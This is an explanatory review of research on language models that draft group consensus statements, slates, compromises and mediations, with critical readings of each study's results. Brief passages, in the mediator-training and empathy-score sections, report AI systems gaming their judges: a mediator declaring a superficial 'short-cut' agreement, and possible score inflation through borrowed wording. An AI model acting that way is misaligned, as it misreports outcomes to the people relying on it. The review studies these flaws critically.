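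Choosing the best token at every step can lead to a draft with no good continuation, so the method uses a beam search. The program keeps four unfinished drafts, extends each with several likely tokens, and multiplies the probabilities along each draft to get a score for every person. It then keeps the four drafts whose worst-off person scores highest, and repeats. At the end, the model edits the winning draft, but the fairness rule doesn't control this step.

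This works only if a person's opinion changes the probabilities of the relevant words. In a small test, Blair and Larson told Llama 3.1 8B that a user was vegetarian and compared a sentence about chicken enchiladas with one about tofu enchiladas. As they had hoped, the largest change in probability came at the word that differed between the two sentences.

The experiments then compared methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 4 means that the tokens had a typical probability of one in four. Each statement's score was its highest perplexity under any person's copy of the model, so lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.87, the best of four complete statements 6.35, a prompted version of the Habermas Machine 9.67, and the original machine's statements 15.69.

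This comparison is strongly biased towards beam search, because Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new statements, guided the search and scored the results. Chinchilla wrote the original machine's statements, and Llama may assign lower probability to text in another model's style, whatever its content.

Further tests in the paper's appendix gave less favorable results. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions, and the statements' perplexity was measured with both Gemma and Llama. GPT-4.1 ranked the statements from each person's point of view. The last column shows the worst rank a method's statement received from any person's point of view, where 6 is last.

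| Method | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 complete statements | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 5 complete statements | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search with 4 drafts | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 complete statements and picking the one that best suits the worst-off person beat beam search on every measure. Beam search also lost to the best of only five statements when Llama did the scoring, which suggests that it had partly overfit to Gemma's scores. Beam search did worse when it kept eight drafts instead of four. Blair and Larson think it discards good drafts too early because it must score them before they are finished.

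A more serious problem is that the probability a model assigns to a text may be a poor indicator of whether a person agrees with it. Blair and Larson checked this with 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. The more of a person's opinion they gave the model, the better its probabilities matched that person's ratings. But they describe the correlation as "still somewhat low" even when the model had the full opinion.

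One reason may be that people accept things they would never write. Dan might agree that his friends should leave by nine without ever proposing it. Choosing statements by low perplexity may also favor bland text. When Blair and Larson used 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, the beam search statement had a perplexity of 3.29 and recommended better housing, transport and infrastructure. The prompted Habermas Machine's statement had a much worse perplexity of 14.08, but it included traffic cameras, arts education and protection for tenants. When one resident makes a specific request, the models of the other 40 are bound to assign it a low probability.

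Blair and Larson do have a firm guarantee when the result is a lottery over statements. They set each statement's probability to maximise the Nash product of everyone's expected scores. No subgroup can then use its proportional share of the probability to make one of its members better off without making another member worse off. If three people wanted only statement A and two wanted only statement B, the lottery would select A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

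That is fair before the draw, but two or three people will be unhappy after it. Blair and Larson did not obtain such a guarantee for a single statement. They recommend using their statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

### Several statements instead of one

If three people in a group want only statement A and two want only statement B, the group could publish both. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. Each statement should express the whole view of an equal share of the population.

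Their process queries a language model in two ways. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, it writes a new statement meant to suit as many members of a group as the process requires at that point.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the search with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

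Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. If 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement "excellently" or better, at least one of them must rate their assigned statement from the slate at least that highly. The same holds for every other rating level.

The proof starts with the first of those 20 people to receive a statement. All 20 were still waiting at that point, so at least one available statement had a 20th-highest rating of "excellently" or better. The process chose a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high, and this person was among the 20 who liked it most.

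The guarantee is only that at least one member of such a group will be well represented. A group of 19 is too small to qualify, although a longer slate would lower the minimum size.

The proof also assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by hiding one of each person's ratings and asking the model to guess it. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time.

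GPT-4o was poor at finding people who might agree on a statement, so the researchers used a separate program to group people with similar views. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each group. In random sets of four people, its statement had a higher minimum rating than any of the four people's own statements 61 per cent of the time, according to GPT-4o's own predictions of the ratings. Taking the best of four attempts raised this to 79 per cent.

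The opinions of a whole country would not fit in one prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a process that can show the model only a small part of the population at a time can't guarantee representation with a reasonable number of queries. That worst case requires a very unusual pattern of opinion, in which almost any set of people has a statement that only they like. If opinions are more structured, a random sample is enough, and the sample size needed doesn't grow with the population.

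### The abortion experiment

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to explain their views on abortion at length. Their process turned the answers into five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship, along with measures other than laws to make abortion less common.

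A new sample of 100 residents then rated how well each statement captured their view. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the total rating. They did the same for five statements that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original answers.

| People's rating of their matched statement | Full process | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
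| "Excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The more elaborate process left 84 of 100 strangers feeling excellently or exceptionally represented, which is impressive on such a divisive subject. But the single prompt did the same for 78, only six fewer. Matching people to statements after they had rated them raised both figures.

Fish and colleagues also checked each slate for groups that would have had a better statement on the other slate. The largest such group had five people when they checked their own slate and nine when they checked the single prompt's slate. Both are well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee, but the check covered only a handful of the possible alternatives.

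For high-stakes decisions, they advise users to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as on the slate, and adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group that the slate had failed to represent. This would protect people from some of the model's mistakes, but participants would have to read much more.

### What changed in 2025

The first version of generative social choice fixed the number of statements and let them be any length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) instead limits the total number of words. The process determines how many statements to write, and larger groups get more of the words. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, the nine get nine-tenths of the words, because two statements of equal length would give a misleading picture.

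The new guarantee holds even when the model makes mistakes, but it weakens as the mistakes grow. If the predicted ratings can be wrong by up to one point and everything else works perfectly, a group may end up two points worse off than the original guarantee allows. If the model's statements attract only half as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group must be twice as large to be covered. Allowing for mistakes is more realistic than assuming a perfect model, but GPT-4o's average error in the earlier study was about one point, and individual errors can be larger.

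The 2025 version also works with ordinary text, so participants don't have to complete a detailed survey. Boehmer and colleagues tried it on three sets of drug reviews and on the suggestions from Bowling Green. For Bowling Green, the process had 164 words to represent 41 people, or four words each. Its slate scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a single prompt and 2.76 for a version that wrote five statements of any length. The process also had the highest average score on all three sets of drug reviews.

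GPT-4o scored these slates, and no reviewer or resident rated them. The scoring prompt differed from the one that had guided the process, and the two prompts' predictions had a fairly low correlation. This makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one of the prompts predicts people's preferences poorly. Boehmer and colleagues say the method should at most inform decisions, not automate them.

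### When to use a slate

A slate is most useful when somebody needs to know what people think. In the abortion experiment, people gave the ten statements an average rating of 2.74, between "moderately" and "well", but rated their matched statement above 5. Some of this difference comes from how matches were chosen, but some reflects real disagreement. A politician would learn more from five clear statements, each supported by a fifth of the public, than from one vague enough for everybody to sign.

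But after a slate is chosen, someone may still have to make a single decision. Chooi and colleagues point out that a slate can protect minorities even when none of its statements expresses common ground. A legislature that publishes five views on abortion still has to decide what the law will be, and Ruth and Dan can't each follow their own rule about guests on the same Tuesday night.

A group can check whether a decision divides into parts before accepting that only one side can get its way. The roommates' trade gave Ruth her quiet hours and Dan his guests. Public money can also be divided, and Boehmer and colleagues hope to extend their method to participatory budgeting, in which residents choose how a city spends part of its funds. Each group would then control a share of the money instead of a share of the statement's words. In 2025, the researchers judged that GPT-4o could not yet invent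 popular projects and estimate their costs.

A group has to make a single decision when everyone must live under the same rule at the same time. The proportional veto is then a sensible way to remove the options that a large minority most objects to. If several options survive, Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score.

A statement can survive the veto without being a good compromise. In the five-person example, C would have survived even if it had said only that the council should keep listening to residents, as long as people ranked it second. The group should also ask each member whether they prefer the winner to their fallback. If the two people who wanted B say no, the group has found the least unpopular statement but not a compromise.

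## Training small models to write balanced compromises

The methods in the last two sections need a large model to write and score many statements each time a group wants an answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted a small model that could write a balanced compromise on the first attempt. In their study for the Toyota Research Institute, published in April 2026, they had Claude 3 Opus write compromises, kept those that seemed most balanced, and trained two smaller models to imitate them.

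The starting data consisted of 2,400 pairs of opposing views about parks, churches, neighbourhoods and other shared places. In half of the pairs, one writer feels safe and the other doesn't. In the rest, one feels welcome and the other excluded. Each writer describes a place, explains the feeling and suggests improvements.

One writer feels safe in a close-knit neighbourhood and suggests more streetlights. The other feels less safe in a local park later in the evening because of drug use and intimidating behaviour, and wants security, cameras and a ban on drug users. The researchers compare two proposals. In the first, neighbours take turns hosting evening activities in the park, such as children's games, and in the second, motion-activated lights and discreet cameras are installed. They call the first proposal balanced and the second unbalanced, saying that lights and cameras do nothing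 for the community ties that the first writer values.

Yet the lights and cameras give both writers something they asked for, while the evening activities give neither writer anything they asked for. The researchers are judging by the writers' interests instead of their positions, which is reasonable but relies on a guess about what would make the second writer feel safe.

### A score for balance

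The researchers measured balance automatically with a score adapted from *Modeling Empathic Similarity in Personal Narratives* (Shen, Sap and colleagues, 2023). Two stories are empathically similar if their narrators would empathise with each other. For example, someone lonely in a small town might empathise with someone isolated in a new job, although the events are different. The score is meant to reflect similarity in the main event, the emotional reaction and the moral.

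A program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers like those Tessler and colleagues used to compare opinions with group statements. It then scores a pair of texts by treating their embeddings as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts the program until these scores fit people's ratings of pairs of stories.

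Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained their scorer on 2,000 pairs of personal stories and 1,000 pairs of views about places. They then used it to compare each proposal with the two views, and defined the neutrality gap as the difference:

neutrality gap = |score for view A − score for view B|

A proposal that scores 0.8 for one view and 0.5 for the other has a gap of 0.3. The researchers call a proposal "empathically neutral" when its gap is close to zero.

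The ratings behind the score are noisy. Two people rated each of Shen and colleagues' story pairs, and their agreement was 0.14, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The best scorer's results correlated with the ratings at only 0.36.

### Feeding the scores back

The main method uses the scores to guide Claude's revisions:

1. Claude lists the suggestions in each view and what they have in common.
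2. It writes several compromises.
3. The scorer compares each one with both views.
4. Claude receives a compromise with its two scores and writes new versions that are meant to score higher. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

The researchers compared the feedback method with a single prompt, with step-by-step reasoning (the first two steps alone), and with a version in which Claude scored its own work. Each method produced four compromises per pair, and the four with the smallest gaps out of the 16 became training examples. About half of the examples came from the feedback method and fewer than 1 per cent from the single prompt. The feedback method had an advantage because it revised its compromises using the same scorer that selected the examples.

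The proposals for a second park show how the methods differ. One writer feels safe there when other people are around and says the park has no fences, gates or visitor checks, which is "good and bad". The other is bothered by dogs off the lead and wants stricter rules and fines. With the single prompt, all four of Claude's proposals were about dogs. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude added fences and a visitor check with registration for dog owners. With feedback, it suggested fenced dog areas away from the main paths, and a gradual plan that starts with signs and education and adds fences only in busy spots, so the park stays open.

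### Equally close or equally far

A small gap doesn't mean that either side likes a proposal. A proposal that scores 0.2 for both views has a gap of zero and would be chosen over one that scores 0.8 and 0.7. The feedback loop partly guards against this because its prompts tell Claude to aim for higher scores, but the final selection is based only on the gap. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge this and leave raising both scores to future work.

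Their church example shows how a proposed compromise can leave the main disagreement unresolved. The first writer loves their church, would change nothing about its practices, and would offer the gospel to people who feel excluded. The second feels that organised religion shuts out LGBT+ people and wants churches to include everyone without exception. With feedback, Claude proposed mediated discussions, a liaison committee, open dialogue sessions and a scheme pairing newcomers with existing members. None of these settles whether the church would change anything the second writer objects to. When Claude scored its own work, it made a more concrete suggestion, inclusive services on alternate weekends, which the researchers thought might go "too far too fast".

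Their comments on these examples are also a weak guide to quality. They criticise the step-by-step method's "open dialogue sessions" for lacking clear goals, then praise an almost identical proposal from the feedback method.

The score also may not reflect empathy well. The views came from a dataset that some of the same researchers had described a year earlier in *Empathy Prediction from Diverse Perspectives* (Chen, Carter and colleagues, 2025). Participants wrote about a place where they felt safe or welcome, then rated their own empathy for opposing stories. Cosine scores from a similar scorer correlated at 0.27 with these ratings. In a test with another embedding model, the correlation was just 0.08 for people whose stories were not in the training data. Claude 3 Opus's predictions of the ratings reached a correlation of about 0.09 at best, which may explain why its scores for its own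 compromises were of so little use.

### What 50 raters preferred

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then asked 50 people in the US to judge the compromises. Each rater read five pairs of views and took the side of either the positive or the negative writer throughout. For each pair, they rated from 1 to 100 how acceptable that writer would find each of four compromises and the other writer's own suggestions.

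| Text | Rated highest (%) | Rated second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, first example | 37 | 33 |
| Feedback, second example | 40 | 29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 | 24 |
| Single prompt | 5 | 13 |
| Other writer's suggestions | 0 | 1 |

Two of the four compromises came from the feedback method, so it would have won half the time if all four had been equally good. It won 77 per cent of the time, a clear advantage. The lead of step-by-step reasoning over the single prompt could be due to chance.

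It is less clear that the empathy scores caused the improvement, because the feedback method revised its drafts and the two methods it was compared with did not. The raters never saw the version in which Claude revised using its own scores, which would have been the natural comparison. Length may also have helped, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments tended to favour longer statements. In the dog example, the first feedback proposal has 54 words and the first step-by-step proposal has 18.

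The researchers had raters play a role to keep their personal opinions out of the results. The people who wrote the views therefore did not judge the compromises, and a stand-in may react very differently from the writer. When several people in the 2025 dataset rated their empathy for the same story, the highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 67 points on a scale from 1 to 100.

The disputes were artificial too. The two writers had never met and were usually describing different places of the same type, so neither had to live with what the other wanted. Raters also didn't say whether a proposal was better than leaving the place as it was, and a proposal could rank first among the five texts without being better than that.

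### Teaching the small models

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, open models small enough to run without a data centre. They began with one round of ordinary fine-tuning on the selected compromises. They then used contrastive training, which shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same pair of views. The good answer was one of Claude's selected compromises, and the bad one was the fine-tuned model's own answer.

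These labels are rough. The paper describes the good examples as ones that human raters preferred, but the raters saw compromises for only 100 of the 2,400 pairs. For the other 2,300, a "good" compromise was one with a small neutrality gap. No one checked whether people would accept the "bad" ones, so some may be acceptable.

Training reduces a loss with two terms:

L = −log[1 / (1 + e^(−s_good))] − log[1 / (1 + e^(s_bad))]

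Here s is the log probability the model assigns to the whole text. The first term falls as the good compromise becomes more likely, and the second falls as the bad one becomes less likely.

The loss comes from *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which designed it to fix a problem with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method. DPO widens the gap in probability between good and bad answers, so a good answer can become less likely during training as long as the bad one's probability falls faster. The newer loss raises the probability of the good answer. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried both, the models trained with DPO became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, a sign that they had forgotten more of what they knew.

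The equation in the Toyota study leaves out part of the 2024 original, in which s compares the model's current probability for a text with its probability before this training. With that comparison, s starts at zero and both terms matter. Without it, s is a large negative number. For example, a text of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one in four, has an s of about −69. The second term is then practically zero, so making the bad compromise less likely gains almost nothing. The formula as printed would mostly repeat the ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers' code may differ, for example by averaging over tokens.

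They measured the result with ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a text shares with a reference text, in this case one of Claude's compromises. A score of 1 means all the words match.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Best of five attempts | 0.193 | 0.191 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.255 | 0.256 |
| Fine-tuned, then contrastive training | 0.315 | 0.318 |

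Both models came to write much more like Claude. However, the fine-tuned versions had gone through the training examples once, and contrastive training added eight more passes. Nine passes of ordinary fine-tuning might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test this.

Word overlap also doesn't measure whether a compromise is good. "Dogs must be on a lead" and "Dogs must not be on a lead" have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.92. A new compromise that both writers would love could score close to zero if it used different words from Claude's.

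The researchers therefore also measured the neutrality gap on 100 test pairs for a Mistral model trained with a related loss. This loss required the good answer to beat the bad one by a larger margin when the two shared few words. The model's gaps were much smaller than the original model's and approached those of Claude's selected compromises. This shows the small model learned what the scorer rewards, and the doubts about the scorer still apply.

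No one rated the small models' compromises for acceptability, so the examples are the best evidence of their quality. In one example, the first writer enjoys a friendly riverside trail. The second describes a river walk where several people have been attacked, and asks for night guards and cameras. The trained Llama model proposed places to rest and volunteer patrols in "approachable uniforms". The researchers call this balanced, but someone afraid of being attacked may not accept volunteers in place of guards.

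### Looking for a text between two others

Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, also use embeddings to find compromises, but they include the fallback that the Toyota study lacks. They imagine a community writing a shared document, such as a constitution. Each member's ideal text and the status quo are points in a space, and a member accepts a proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is.

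Everyone starts in a coalition of one. A mediator repeatedly picks two coalitions and proposes a text that falls between their positions, closer to that of the larger coalition. Members who accept it form a new coalition, and the process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

In a small example, the ideal texts of three people, A, B and C, are 9, 6 and 8 units from the status quo. The mediator offers B and C a text that is 1 unit from each of their ideals. Both accept, and because two out of three is a majority, the process ends without anyone asking A. The other distances in the example imply that the text is 4 units from A's ideal, so A would have accepted it too. Because the procedure stops once it reaches a majority, it can miss a compromise that suits everyone.

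The proposal's exact position also matters. If three people are at 0 on a line and one is at 1, a weighted average puts the proposal at 0.25. Briman and colleagues say they intend to use a weighted average, but their formula minimises the weighted sum of the distances, which would put the proposal at 0 and give the minority nothing. Squaring the distances would produce the average.

Tests of the process used up to 1,000 simulated members. Some were strictly self-interested, and others sometimes accepted a proposal that was worse for them than the status quo. In some runs, nobody could leave a coalition unless enough of its members approved. When that rule applied to strictly self-interested members, some runs still had no majority after 10,000 rounds, but all the other combinations of member type and exit rule reached one.

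In the version with real text, GPT-3.5 wrote each member's ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming, in at most 15 words. To mediate between two coalitions, it wrote ten sentences combining theirs, and the program chose the one whose embedding was closest to the weighted average of the two coalitions' embeddings. With the best prompt, a majority formed after an average of 4.8 rounds, compared with 7.5 when GPT-3.5 wrote only one combined sentence and 41.8 when it wrote a random one.

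Asking for a combination helps a lot, and choosing among ten helps a little more. But the test involved no people, only simulated members who judged sentences by distance. The mediator chose sentences by distance too, so it was bound to do well. The members also had little to disagree about, because their sentences all came from one request for ways to tackle the same problem.

Searching for a compromise between two texts may also lead a mediator to miss the best solutions. A model asked to combine "open the window" and "keep the window shut" might well write "open it halfway". Follett's solution, opening a window in the next room, came from asking why each reader wanted the window open or shut.

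### Does distance track what people accept?

Briman and colleagues assume that people prefer texts closer to their own, but acknowledge that this may not hold on every topic. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this assumption in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, using 11 datasets in which 1,462 people had written opinions and rated or voted on other statements. For each person, they checked which of two differently rated statements was closer to the person's own text. Four standard embedding models placed the preferred statement closer 58 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

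Even this modest success came largely from similar wording. People who agree often use similar words, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 875 opinions in two ways to separate wording from opinion. One version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. One writer wanted something to be legal because religion has no place in politics. One program gave a higher score to the version saying that it should be illegal and that religion has a place in politics (0.87) than to the version that agreed with the writer (0.82).

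*ArguAgent* (2026) describes a tool for grouping students with different views in science lessons. It reports the same problem with an OpenAI program, which placed "Objects DO change shape" close to "Objects DON'T change shape".

Blair and colleagues also trained the programs on thousands of examples like the rewritten opinions, but about other issues, to make them rely less on wording. The table shows how often each program put the preferred text closer before and after this training.

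| Program | Real statements (%) | Rewritten opinions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 → 68.6 | 48.3 → 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 → 63.0 | 26.7 → 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 → 61.1 | 6.3 → 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 → 58.6 | 8.2 → 27.4 |

The e5 result raises a concern about the Toyota study, whose scorer is built on a model from the same family. Training the scorer on empathy ratings may have helped, but the training data didn't include pairs designed to separate opinion from wording. If the scorer has the same weakness, Claude could raise a proposal's score by borrowing phrases from both writers without giving either of them what they want.

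Votes from the people concerned help more than general training. Blair and colleagues used votes on a topic to learn which parts of the embedding mattered for it, which raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy on real statements to 77.6 per cent. About 50 comparisons were enough to beat the general training. A mediator like the one Briman and colleagues propose could use such a measure to predict whether each member prefers a new text to the status quo, but at that accuracy more than one in five predictions would be wrong.

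## Reinforcement learning in simulated conflicts

The small models in the last section learned to imitate compromises that Claude had written. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model's own attempts, so the model could find compromises that nobody has shown it. But reinforcement learning needs thousands of disputes and a score for every attempt. These would be slow and expensive to collect from people, so researchers have mostly used language models to play the parties and score the attempts.

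### Two copies of one model

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, by having two copies of it discuss moral dilemmas. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas. Some are about high-stakes professional decisions, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. Others are about relationships or everyday etiquette, such as what to do about a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas.

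Gemini also wrote 25 pairs of opposing personas, each with a single absolute goal. One persona always wants the cheapest option, for example, and its opponent wants premium resources. Training then works as follows:

1. The program picks a dilemma and a pair of personas, and gives one persona to each copy.
2. The copies take turns proposing solutions. Their instructions tell them to pursue their own goal while allowing for what the other seems to want. They see only the last two turns.
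3. After each round, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, decides whether they have agreed on the same concrete plan. Its instructions rule out vague principles and grudging surrender.
4. If the copies agree within seven rounds, one of them writes up the solution and GPT-4o mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they don't agree, the score is zero.

The score measures "Collective Agency", a goal that members of the same team proposed earlier. It combines knowledge, benevolence, power (the ability to carry out intentions) and vitality (the ability to renew and grow). The scoring prompt instructs the judge, GPT-4o mini, to "reward synthesis, not balance-by-compromise", which matches Follett's preference for integration over compromise. The judge is given both personas, but the rubric doesn't measure how well the solution serves either of them.

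The personas are also a poor substitute for stakeholders. The program draws them at random, so in the ventilator dilemma one copy may argue for a quick decision and the other for a careful one, with neither representing a patient. One pair disagrees only about whether to write the answer as a business memo or a friendly conversation.

### From scores to updates

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each dilemma and pair of personas, the model produces eight separate dialogues. GRPO compares each dialogue's score with the others' to get its advantage:

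advantage = (score − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

Suppose one dialogue scores 5, five score 4, one scores 3, and one ends without agreement and scores 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.41.

| Result | Number of dialogues | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 | 1 | +1.06 |
| Score of 4 | 5 | +0.35 |
| Score of 3 | 1 | −0.35 |
| No agreement (0) | 1 | −2.47 |

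Training makes the words in dialogues with a positive advantage more likely and the words in those with a negative advantage less likely. If the failed dialogue had scored 4, the mean would have been 4 and the ordinary agreements would have had an advantage of zero. A single failure therefore causes training to reinforce every ordinary agreement in the group.

For each token in a dialogue, the algorithm tries to increase this quantity:

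min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

A is the advantage, and ρ (rho) is the token's current probability divided by its probability before the update. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, raising the probability of a token in a good dialogue by more than 20 per cent in one update brings no further gain. Anantaprayoon and colleagues dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing directly limits the total change over many updates.

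The updates covered the dialogue but not the final answer, which was considered a simple summary. Every token in a dialogue received the same advantage, so an empty compliment received as much credit as the idea that settled the dispute. About a quarter of the training dialogues were in groups where all eight dialogues had the same score, so the model learned nothing from them.

### What the training improved

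The researchers tested the model on 100 new dilemmas, each with new personas suited to it. They compared it with the original Qwen and with a version trained alone to pursue Collective Agency, without negotiating. GPT-5.2 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted. The table shows how often the first model in each row won. The last column comes from 100 open-ended questions that didn't call for negotiation.

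| Comparison | Conflict resolution (%) | Collective Agency, dilemmas (%) | Collective Agency, open questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiating vs original | 63.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Trained by negotiating vs trained alone | 72.8 | 51.4 | 40.4 |
| Trained alone vs original | 41.8 | 58.0 | 68.7 |

These figures come from answers generated with some randomness in word choice. When the models always output the most likely word, the win rate over the original for conflict resolution was only 57 per cent and varied a lot between runs.

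The model trained alone got better at Collective Agency and worse at resolving conflicts, so the scoring goal doesn't explain the improvement by itself. But that model also learned from different questions and scored its own answers. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from negotiating and how much from practising on dilemmas.

The trained model needed 1.6 rounds on average to agree, compared with 2.1 for the original. Faster agreement isn't necessarily an improvement, since the model trained alone needed only 1.7 rounds and its solutions lost to the original's. During training, the lowest score in each group of test dialogues rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest was close to 5 from early on. The model seems to have learned more about avoiding bad negotiations than about improving on its best solutions.

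Other abilities barely changed. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 28.6 to 26.6 per cent, or about four questions out of 198, while scores for mathematics and following instructions rose slightly. The decline was clearer on open-ended questions, where the model lost to the one trained alone about 60 per cent of the time.

One test dilemma shows what GPT-5.2 counted as a good resolution. A therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained model recommends guiding the client to confess voluntarily, which according to its answer "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". The answer doesn't cover what to do if the client refuses, when the therapist would have to choose between confidentiality and justice. GPT-5.2 preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticised for promising exoneration, although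 both answers promised it.

### Training a mediator

The two copies of Qwen argued for their own goals, but in *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a mediator to help other people settle. They took 972 cases from 15 Chinese books on mediation. Most were disputes between neighbours, at work, within families or over land. Language models rebuilt the written accounts as dialogues with an average of 3.5 parties.

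The mediator uses a small planning model to choose one of 11 strategies and Qwen2.5-7B to put the chosen strategy into words. The strategies include asking a party to see the other side, citing the law, bringing in a friend, and staying vague about who was to blame for something minor.

The planner first learned by imitation, predicting which strategy the mediator used at each point in the rebuilt dialogues. It then practised on 1,000 simulated disputes in which language models played the parties. After each of the mediator's remarks, another model answered a multiple-choice question about whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been resolved. The program converted the answer into a reward, averaged over several attempts.

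An algorithm called REINFORCE then gave each choice of strategy credit for the rewards that followed:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward straight after the choice, r₂ is the next one, and γ (gamma) is 0.999. An early question can therefore get nearly full credit for a settlement many turns later. The planner should become more likely to choose strategies with a high G. (The update in the paper has a minus sign that would do the opposite, but the results suggest this is a misprint.)

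Wei and colleagues also measured how far the parties moved on a four-step scale: denying responsibility, accepting part of it, negotiating details, and accepting the settlement.

| Version | Disputes resolved (%) | Average turns | Average steps moved per party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained planner | 69 | 12.6 | 0.80 |
| After imitation | 77 | 11.6 | 0.97 |
| After reinforcement learning | 91 | 10.3 | 0.99 |

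The best untrained model in the comparison, a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, resolved 86 per cent. Choosing strategies at random resolved 68 per cent, so the choice of strategy clearly affects the score.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of resolved disputes by 14 percentage points, but the parties moved only 0.02 steps further. The reward doesn't depend on the parties' movement, and the test used the same kind of simulated parties and judge as training. So the planner may partly have learned what leads the judge to label a dispute resolved.

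Wei and colleagues call this problem "short-cut resolution", in which a mediator gets a superficial agreement and ends the conversation early. In one dispute, Mr Li's cats had bitten Mrs Qiu while she was walking her dog. A mediator played by ChatGPT announced after 12 turns that both had agreed to compromise. It got full marks without settling who would pay what. The trained mediator took 14 turns and got both to accept that Mr Li would pay part of the medical costs, though the agreement didn't specify an amount.

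### Learning rules from real groups

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations between real people. Its system, GUIDE, improves a written set of rules by trying out changes and keeping those that help. GUIDE never changes the model's weights, so it isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

The researchers began with 144 groups, each with three people and a facilitator played by Gemini 3 Flash, which followed instructions they had written for each task. Each group discussed a political question, chose a charity and divided some money, for a total of 432 sessions. In the money game, players A and B could share $9, A and C $7, B and C $5, or all three $10. Anyone left out got nothing.

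GUIDE starts with no rules. One model draws lessons from the transcripts and participants' survey answers, and another turns the lessons into rules. The facilitator then decides whether to speak, and what to say, at various moments in recorded conversations, once with the new rules and once with the old. A judge model compares the two decisions without being told which rules produced which. Another model identifies which individual rules helped or hurt each decision, and GUIDE eventually drops rules that do more harm than good.

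After 30 rounds there were 53 rules, many of them about restraint, such as the facilitator staying quiet while people are exchanging messages quickly and not going over an agreement the group has already made. On held-out conversations, the judge preferred the learned rules to the researchers' instructions 61.4 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

The researchers then tried the rules with 154 new groups.

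| Measure | Researchers' instructions | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort in speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Agreed on a charity (%) | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Agreed who would share the money (%) | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Shares added up correctly (%) | 84.6 | 76.8 |
| Facilitator's turns per session | 5.3 | 4.0 |

The facilitator said less, and people reported less friction. All three outcomes were slightly worse, though the differences could be due to chance. Among groups that agreed on who would share the money, the number that left some of it unallocated rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138. The learned rules left out some practical constraints, such as the requirement to use whole dollars.

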